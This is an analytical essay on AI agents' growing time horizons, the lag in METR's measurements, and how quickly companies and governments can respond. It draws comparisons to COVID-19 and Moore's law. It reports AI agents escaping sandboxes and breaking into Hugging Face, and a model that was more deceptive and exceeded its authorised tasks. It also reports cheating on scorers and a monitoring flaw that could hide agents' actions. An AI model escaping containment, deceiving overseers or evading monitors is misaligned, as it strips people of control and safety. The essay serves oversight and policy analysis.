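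A test suite can no longer measure agents' time horizons reliably once they solve most of its longest tasks. METR's tests in November 2025 had a ceiling of about 10 to 15 hours, and METR knew that this would soon be too low. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes work already under way on longer tasks and repairs to existing ones. On 8 May, 99 days after the enlarged suite of January 2026 appeared, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next suite appeared 196 days after the notice. At the recent pace, the frontier time horizon grows about 3.5-fold in that time.

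Interpolating between Claude Mythos Preview in March and Astra in September suggests that agents passed 20 hours in about May 2026. METR had argued that neither precursor was likely below that level, so a warning system should catch agents passing it. But no reading clearly above 20 hours appeared until November, about half a year later. This delay from the ceiling was longer than any in the table, and it mattered more for a danger horizon of 20 or 40 hours.

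As agents approach the ceiling, the confidence intervals widen mostly at the top. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 to 350 minutes, extends a factor of 2.2 above and below the central estimate. For Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the upper end was above 20 hours, more than four times as high. The Decoder reports that METR considers this upper limit likely noise from limited test data. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, extends a factor of 5.5 above the central estimate of 12 hours but only 2.4 below it. The upper end is less certain because only failures can limit it, and the best agents fail few tasks.

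METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure is now out of date, probably because METR corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March, 11 days after it first published the model's horizon. Anyone who waits for a figure to settle has to add the wait to the lag.

These errors do less harm to comparisons between models. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR notes that it is highly correlated across models. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same percentage, so the trend between the two did not change. But the same correction would change how close each model is to a trigger set at a fixed number of hours.

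Cheating may not cancel out in this way, because models can differ in how often they cheat. Counting cheating runs as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a 42% increase equivalent to almost two months of progress at the recent pace. METR counts them as failures, which is sensible for measuring whether an agent can do the work. Someone worried about loss of control might want both figures, since finding an unintended way past a scorer is also a capability, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do that.

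### Longer tasks and open-ended ones

The obvious remedy is to build harder tests before they are needed. Recruiting programmers to time on them is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because many would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost about $480,000. By comparison, METR said in late 2025 that each of its main areas of work could use around $5 million in 2026.

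More money can't speed up the timing of people on long tasks. A person working full-time needs a year to finish a work-year task, however many others attempt it in parallel. At the recent pace, the frontier horizon grows tenfold in that year, so it could rise from 200 hours to a work-year by the time METR had timed people on a work-year task. METR therefore can hardly avoid relying on estimates for the longest tasks.

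New task suites also become outdated faster than they used to. Lee expected tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours to keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years, which was reasonable at the six- or seven-month doubling time he was using. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, raising the ceiling from 16 hours to 160 adds only 12 months. METR took about a year to go from planning longer tasks to publishing the November results, so it would have to begin the next suite almost as soon as it finished this one.

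An alternative is to use a task with no fixed end. METR's "expenditure horizon", as The Decoder describes it, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, assuming labour at $150 an hour. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The top figure would pay for 22 hours of human labour, but the measure is too different from a 50% time horizon to compare the two directly.

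A contest to speed up training avoids the pass-or-fail ceiling, because contestants can usually make training a little faster still. It also counts the cost of the agents and their experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. But one contest is weak evidence about other kinds of work, and its results may already have been out of date when they were published. The Decoder cautions that the newest generation of models could change the results.

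### Stand-ins for a horizon

General indices such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* give quicker estimates because they use benchmark scores that companies and testers already publish. At Naam's rate of five points per doubling, a three-point error in a model's score changes the estimated 80% horizon by about 50%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of Opus 4.6. Todd's index-based estimate for Astra was also close to METR's measurement.

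Above the longest horizon METR can measure, though, converting points to hours becomes guesswork. A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index. An index is more useful as an early sign that METR or someone else should test a model properly than as a substitute for that test.

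OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which could be available even earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and a developer can calculate it before turning the model into an agent. OpenAI has published its own measurements, including one for its next internal model, so they cover the period before release, which METR's chart never does.

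But perplexity has a poor record as a stand-in for a time horizon. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over those years, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Nearly all of that increase came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. The scores also depend on how a developer splits text into units and on the data it uses, so it is hard to compare them across companies.

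OpenAI's figures on research work are more informative about autonomy, and they are fairly recent, since it published October's success rates in November. It also reported that the median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, reached $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, a threshold that had more than doubled in a month. Spending may have risen because researchers had larger budgets, not because agents became more capable. Still, a company could report spending every week without building any tests, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to look more closely. AI companies now decide for themselves what to release, but OpenAI argues that they should have to track and publish such indicators.

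### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access to unreleased models can shorten the part of the lag that public benchmarks cannot. METR's investigation of Anthropic ended on 29 October 2026, and its report came out a week later, with results for models that had finished training only weeks before. The public therefore learned something about these models before it could use them, whereas people could use GPT-6 Astra before they saw its results.

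Even with access, some findings came late. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The models dated from 15 July, and METR published its doubts about them on 5 November, 113 days later, which is long enough for task horizons to double once at the recent pace.

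Part of this delay arose because the visit was a one-off. METR began work inside Anthropic only on 12 August, although the process had started earlier in the year, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. The two organisations had to agree on what METR could see, and METR then had to learn how to interpret it. An evaluator who stayed at a company would go through this only once. Anthropic has promised such "embedded" evaluators as part of its commitment to slow the pace of AI development. McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from that commitment, but he thinks it illustrates well why evaluators are useful.

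Embedded evaluators would still need permission to publish. According to thezvi, METR's report on Anthropic was about 100 pages long before the company redacted it. METR could say that something was missing, but an outsider can't learn from such a notice how close the newest internal model's task horizon is to a work-month.

A modest improvement would be to agree in advance on one figure that the company can't redact, such as the time horizon of its best internal model and the date it first used that model. This would reveal much less about how the company trains its models than the evidence Anthropic withheld. If an evaluator published the figure every month, testing took two weeks, and the tasks were hard enough, the latest reading would be two to six weeks old, and the frontier would have grown by 10 to 30% since. For Astra, the frontier had grown by 140%, if OpenAI had the model 60 days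 before release.

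## How long companies and governments take to respond

Even an up-to-date horizon estimate protects people only once someone acts on it. The response time divided by the doubling time gives the number of times agents' horizons double before a countermeasure works. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-month response allows 0.3 doublings and a one-year response allows 3.3.

### Companies after the July incidents

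OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

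OpenAI restarted training 38 days after the disclosure, or about a third of a doubling time. That would have been a fast response if the countermeasure had held, but in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the second restart to 1 October. The response therefore took 72 days counting from July, or two-thirds of a doubling time.

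OpenAI tested its defences harder the second time by having teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation.

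METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

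In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. The decision kept a flawed model from customers but gained little time, because OpenAI already had the model and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The public waited at most about seven weeks longer for a successor to Astra.

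After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. On 30 July, nine days after the disclosure, it reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations were running again under new controls and most of the training had resumed.

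These pauses barely changed the dates when AI is projected to reach dangerous task horizons. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, less than a quarter of the time task horizons take to double, and they covered only part of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

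The pauses show how fast a company can repair its containment once it has decided to, but the 38-day figure may understate the time needed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so some of the work may have started earlier.

### Protecting the weights

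Securing a model's weights takes much longer than repairing a test environment. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and so can an agent that copies them out of the developer's systems.

Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in early April because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer. That took two to three months, or about 0.7 doublings of the task horizon. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights and blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. It did not cover evaluations run by third parties,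 where the incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a company must be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of investment and help from national-security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment, such as hardware that lets people query a model without exposing its weights, still had to be developed.

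Suppose reaching level 5 takes three years, enough time for the task horizon to double ten times at the recent pace. On the steady trend, models reach a work-month horizon in April 2027, or in February 2027 if companies have them internally 60 days before release. To reach level 5 by that February, a company would have had to start in February 2024, three months before RAND published its report. It therefore makes little sense to delay this countermeasure until there is better evidence about the danger horizon.

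### Laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began 63 months later, in August 2026. At the recent pace, task horizons would double almost 18 times in that period, enough to grow from one second to more than a working week.

This comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them a priority. Counting from that release gives 44 months, or 12 doublings. The duties applied a year before the Commission could enforce them, so companies that wanted to comply had reason to act sooner.

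The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted it in less than nine months, whereas adopting the original rules had taken more than three years.

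American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 12 months (3.3 doublings of the task horizon) after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. But it built on SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months. New York's RAISE Act will take 22 months (six doublings) from its introduction in March 2025 to its effective date in January 2027.

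The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York gives them 72 hours to report. Disclosure can get a warning to the government sooner, but it doesn't stop an agent. If the danger requires securing the weights or halting training, someone still has to order it after the report arrives.

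### Agreements between rivals

A national law can't stop a developer in another country. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

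Getting from an agreement to a first round of talks in about two months, or half the time task horizons take to double, is quick for diplomacy. An alert channel is also simple to set up. Washington and Moscow had their hotline working by the end of August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis and ten weeks after they signed the agreement for it. But a channel, like a disclosure law, only passes on warnings, and someone else still has to respond.

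A limit on what each side may build is harder to agree on. Formal talks on banning nuclear tests began in Geneva in October 1958, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force in October 1963. That took 59 months, long enough for more than 16 doublings. The final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks, so most of that time went into getting the parties ready to agree. The treaty still left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. Limits on AI training would probably face the same problem, since a foreign government can't measure an unreleased model's horizon from outside.

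### The time it takes to be believed

People often spend months deciding whether a warning is right. METR began its investigation of Anthropic on 12 August, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for research acceleration. The 90 days between those dates equal 0.8 doublings of the task horizon.

Even specialists had to change their minds. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez says METR's report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Three months is therefore a reasonable figure for a technical audience with unusually good access. Legislators lack both the access and the technical background, so they would probably take longer.

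An incident convinces people much faster than a trend does. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic took nine days to check its own systems, and there was no debate about whether the disclosure was credible. The full extent of the incident took longer to establish. By late October, three months later, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' activity and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

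### The warning budget

The time left for a response is

crossing date − today − measurement lag − time to be believed

and a countermeasure fits if its response time is no longer than that. The table takes "today" as the day METR published the reading behind each forecast. For a 40-hour danger horizon, that is 8 May 2026, when the best reading was Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours. For a work-month, it is 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update.

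The delay between a model's release and publication has already passed by then, so deducting it again would count it twice. The rest of the measurement lag is the time that companies use their models before release, which is two months if METR's 60-day assumption holds. The table deducts nothing further from the 40-hour forecast because that forecast starts from METR's test of Mythos Preview in March, not from a release date.

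| Months | 40 hours, fast (3.6) | 40 hours, slow (7) | Work-month, fast (3.6) | Work-month, slow (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing date | August 2026 | December 2026 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| From publication to crossing | 3 | 7.5 | 5 | 12 |
| Measurement lag still to come | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Time to be believed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Left for a response** | **0** | **4.5** | **0** | **7** |

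At the fast pace, no warning time is left for either danger horizon. AI has already reached the 40-hour horizon. If OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra 60 days before its release, an agent with that horizon existed by early July, less than two months after the May measurement. Anyone who considered that level dangerous would still have been debating the forecast by then.

The next table compares the responses with these budgets.

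| Response | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months | Fits at the slow pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July disclosure to August restart | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| OpenAI, July disclosure to October restart | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Anthropic's spring security effort | 2 to 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| US-Soviet hotline, from the missile crisis | 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | No |
| California's SB 53 | 12 | 3.3 | 1.7 | No |
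| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 6.1 | 3.1 | No |
| RAND's level 5, if it takes three years | 36 | 10 | 5.1 | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 59 | 16.5 | 8.5 | No |
| EU AI Act, to enforcement | 63 | 17.6 | 9.1 | No |

The times for laws and treaties already include some of the debate about whether to act, so subtracting three months for that debate may count it twice. Without that subtraction, the slow work-month budget would be ten months, just long enough for the hotline but still too short for California's law.

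Legislators would have more time if the danger horizon were longer. With a horizon of one work-year, the same calculation leaves almost 13 months at the fast pace and 32 at the slow one. A state law like California's would fit within either period if the legislature took up a bill at once. Level 5 security and anything as slow as the EU AI Act would still be late.

The uncertainty in the budgets for a 40-hour and a work-month danger horizon is larger than the budgets themselves. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's completion times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the danger horizon doesn't share that error, the crossing date moves by 4.3 months at the fast pace and 8.4 months at the slow one. The slow work-month budget could then be anywhere from -1 to 15 months.

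Naam would say that both columns are too pessimistic, because agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks. Even if the 33-fold gap at OpenAI stopped growing, it would add 18 months at the fast pace. If the danger horizon refers to laboratory staff's hours, that leaves enough time for a law like California's but not for one like New York's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would add more time if it continued. The gap adds no time for things agents have already done, such as breaking into a company.

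### What shortens the response

Agreeing on a trigger beforehand can save most of the three months people spend deciding whether to believe a warning. At the fast pace, that would leave about three months to respond for either danger horizon, which is enough for a company to repair its containment, as OpenAI did between July and October.

OpenAI didn't have to prove that its Astra model was dangerous before it acted. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold until 25 days after the announcement. By contrast, Anthropic said in August that it had not reached its own threshold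 for research acceleration, and that statement stood until METR had spent 11 weeks on the question.

OpenAI responded quickly after years of preparation, having first published the framework in 2023. It also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. One test gave models a chance to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That result is encouraging, unless Astra recognised the test. It is also weak evidence about the next model, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its authorised tasks only weeks later.

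A company can apply the same idea to a single suspicious action. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the July attack, which took days. But the rule only works if the monitors detect the activity, and the vulnerability that METR and Redwood found could have prevented that.

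People can also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had marked some of its monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A trigger is more reliable if the people who check it don't lose working time when it goes off.

Governments can save far more time by having powers already in place. The European Commission can now enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't need another five years to use them. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its provider and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers are much weaker for models that a company uses only internally, and both of METR's precursors could first appear in such models.

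The US Congress could use its subpoena power to shorten the time it takes for a warning to be believed. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Legislators could then see the evidence without waiting for a new disclosure law, and a closed hearing would address some of Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals.

Practice may also help companies respond faster. In July OpenAI had to work out for each workload whether it could safely resume, and the hold on its largest run lasted until late August. In September, with some of the new controls in place, it resumed after 11 days. The two pauses had different causes, so they don't prove that the company learned to get through a pause faster. Regular drills would provide better evidence. A developer could stop all its agents for a day each quarter, time how long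 stopping them took, and record which systems kept running or broke. Outsiders could observe the drill without learning how the models work.

### The evidence dilemma

Measures taken before the evidence is clear may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It describes triggers like those OpenAI used for Astra as one way to reduce the dilemma, because they tie specific measures to new evidence.

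A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that the danger arrives before a later response would be ready, C the cost of acting now, L the loss from being late, and e the share of that loss that early action would prevent. Acting now is worthwhile if

p > C / (e × L)

If the loss from acting too late is 100 times the cost of acting early, and the measure would prevent half of that loss, early action is worthwhile when p, the probability of the loss if no one acts early, is above 2%. It is never worthwhile if the measure would prevent only a hundredth of the loss.

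People who think the loss could be human extinction can set L so high that the rule supports almost any measure. Sceptics are therefore right to ask for evidence about e, which is often easier to get than evidence about p. For example, nobody can test when agents will become able to take over, but OpenAI could test whether agents could escape its sandboxes, and the agents did escape.

The companies' experience gives some idea of C. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Continuous monitoring is a larger burden, requiring roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If monitoring raised a company's total computing needs by 20%, and its computing power tripled every year, it would delay the company by two months. The true delay should be shorter, because monitoring covers only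 part of the company's computing.

OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense. At launch, it restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. If these restrictions last too long, defenders could have weaker tools than attackers using another model.

Early action can also help when the feared danger never occurs. In April, before any of the July incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it had been creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that didn't work and tasks that rewarded cheating. In September, OpenAI's tests found a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in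 their source code in February, but they did not know it was a security problem and had not released a new version. Users could not install the fix until OpenAI reported the flaw more than six months later.

The companies gave up little by taking these measures and could reverse them. A long halt to training would require a larger sacrifice and be harder to undo, especially for a company acting alone, because its rivals may use the time to overtake it. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible", and distinguishes this from the steps a company can take alone. But making that coordination binding would require governments to act, and extending it internationally would require rival states to agree. Both have usually taken longer than the work-month budget allows, so preparation for a coordinated halt has to begin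 while the evidence for needing one is still disputed.

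## When exponential trends were heeded or ignored

Preparing for a halt while the evidence is disputed means acting on a trend before most of the damage occurs. People have responded well to some earlier exponential trends and poorly to others. Chipmakers planned around one for decades, energy forecasters underestimated another year after year, and the British government responded too late to the spread of COVID-19 in March 2020.

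### Britain in March 2020

By 12 March 2020 Britain had reported 590 cases of COVID-19 and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not grasp how fast growth would turn such small numbers into very large ones. By 23 March the official count was 6,650, having doubled about every 3.1 days. *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, an analysis of critical care admissions, suggests that this count included only about 1% of infections.

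The government's scientific advisers understood exponential growth, but they had the wrong doubling time. Their committee, SAGE, recorded in its minutes for 16 March that cases may be doubling every 5 to 6 days. Two days later, Whitty sent the Prime Minister a paper, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that used the same figure to predict when London would run out of intensive care beds. COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 beds, and the paper predicted that the rest would fill in 15 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, which would take only nine days if the number doubled every three days.

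Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before restrictions, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3 days. The longer figures came mostly from early Chinese data. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a modeller from Imperial College London retrospectively puts Britain's doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. The true value is still uncertain, but these European and British estimates are all below five days. SAGE's figure was nearly twice the three-day estimate, about the same ratio as METR's old seven-month doubling time to the recent 3.6 months. An epidemic that doubles every 5.5 days grows sixfold in two weeks, while one that doubles every three days grows 25-fold.

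Some researchers argued for the shorter figure at the time. *Epidemic interventions* reports that Imperial's model assumed five days while a group in Manchester suggested about three. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later said that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March because it saw that the doubling time was three days. The blog julesandjames (2023) points out that the minutes of 16 March contradict him, and Whitty's paper of 18 March supports the blog. On 20 March, *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), by SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised SAGE, put the doubling time for intensive care cases at 3 to 5 days. The Imperial modeller blames some of the delays in confirming important estimates on a rule that several independent groups had to produce comparable results. Such a rule guards against one group's mistake, but an epidemic that doubles every three days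 grows fivefold during each week spent checking.

By then it was too late to keep London's intensive care below its normal capacity. SPI-M-O expected a breach by the end of the month even if new measures began that day, because the measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. Officials also had to wait to see whether a measure was working. Pellis and colleagues found that its effect typically took nine days or more to show up in the case count, and cases could grow eightfold in that time.

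The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an objection from professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The 23,000 figure does come from a model, and nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, but it isn't an extreme extrapolation. Locking down a week earlier would have prevented 80% of deaths if they had doubled every three days throughout that week. The modelled reduction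 of 48% implies an average doubling time of 7.4 days, which makes sense if the advisory restrictions were already slowing the spread. Separately, *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown* found that delaying distancing by 7.49 days doubles expected deaths, which implies almost the same reduction.

Other governments locked down with far fewer COVID-19 cases. According to Pellis and colleagues, India had 434 confirmed cases at lockdown and South Africa had 927, neither with any recorded deaths, while Italy had 7,375 cases and 366 deaths. But India and South Africa had already seen what happened in Italy, so they were responding to visible harm as well as to a growth rate.

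Britain had also seen Italy's outbreak, and by autumn 2020 it had been through its own first wave. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK, Welsh and Northern Irish governments again acted too late as cases rose. It credits all four UK governments with learning from the earlier lockdowns only when the Delta variant arrived in 2021.

### Why growth is hard to picture

Psychologists had studied Whitty's problem long before the pandemic. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, which grew about 2.7-fold each year to reach 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90% of the participants answered with less than half of that.

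When the true series grew as e^(bx), people's predictions grew roughly as e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 treats the doubling time as five times longer than it is. If that person judged AI horizons in the same way, they would take the 3.6-month doubling time to be 18 months, and they would expect GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon to reach a work-month in October 2029 instead of April 2027.

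More data doesn't seem to correct this. A 1978 follow-up is titled *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, so adding another model to METR's chart may do little for readers' intuition. Changing the presentation helps more. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, found that people made much smaller errors when they saw a shrinking series instead of a growing one. METR could invert its measure by stating how many horizons fit into a work-month, which was 250 for o1 in December 2024 and about four for Astra. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves, though less so on a logarithmic scale.

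In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies with Americans to test whether such errors affect support for social distancing. In the first, participants recalled the recent growth in coronavirus cases as roughly linear. In the other two, the researchers warned some participants about this mistake, and those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more than the others did.

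An experiment from later in 2020 by the economists Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele shows how much wording matters. Participants read about a country with 974 cases, which would grow to about a million in 30 days at 26% a day, or to about 13,000 at 9% a day. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the slower growth would avoid, though they did better when they read doubling times instead of daily percentages. When they were asked how much later the country would reach a million cases at the slower rate, the median answer was correct, at about 50 days. People describing the trend in AI horizons should therefore probably give the months left before a threshold is crossed rather than the projected horizon in hours.

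Low guesses are sometimes reasonable, however. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real exponential processes eventually run into limits, so an S-shaped curve may fit better in the long run. A participant who guessed low because they expected the pollution index to level off would have failed the test, even though real pollution might follow that pattern.

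### Chips, clock speeds and solar panels

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. According to The Indian Express, the doubling continued for more than 50 years, but it slowed. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, which cuts growth over a decade from 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

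The industry planned around the slower curve. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software from many companies, and one missing part delays all of them. From the early 1990s American chip companies published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of that decade and ran until 2016. It listed what each supplier would have to deliver up to 15 years ahead and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so companies could start on those problems years before they became urgent.

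Moore's law is the best example of people heeding an exponential trend, but those people were also producing the trend and profiting from it. Something similar is happening with METR's chart. The Indian Express reports that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and chips in the hope of continuing its trend. A roadmap for safeguards could borrow the chipmakers' format by listing the protections due at each horizon and marking in red those nobody can build yet, such as RAND's level 5 security.

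Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, grew alongside the component count and then stopped. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and by November 2002 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.06 gigahertz, a doubling every 21 months. At that pace, processors would have passed 70 gigahertz by the end of 2010. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected slower growth, to more than 11 gigahertz. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and in 2010 ordinary desktop processors still ran at less than 4 gigahertz.

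Heat caused the break in the clock-speed trend. As transistors shrank, engineers could lower the voltage, which kept the heat from each square millimetre of chip roughly constant. Eventually the transistors leaked too much current for the voltage to fall much further, so a faster clock would overheat the chip. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of components kept doubling. Anyone who expected clock speed to keep rising with the number of components would have been badly wrong. Benchmark horizons and agents' ability on real research work could also diverge, and Naam argues that they already have.

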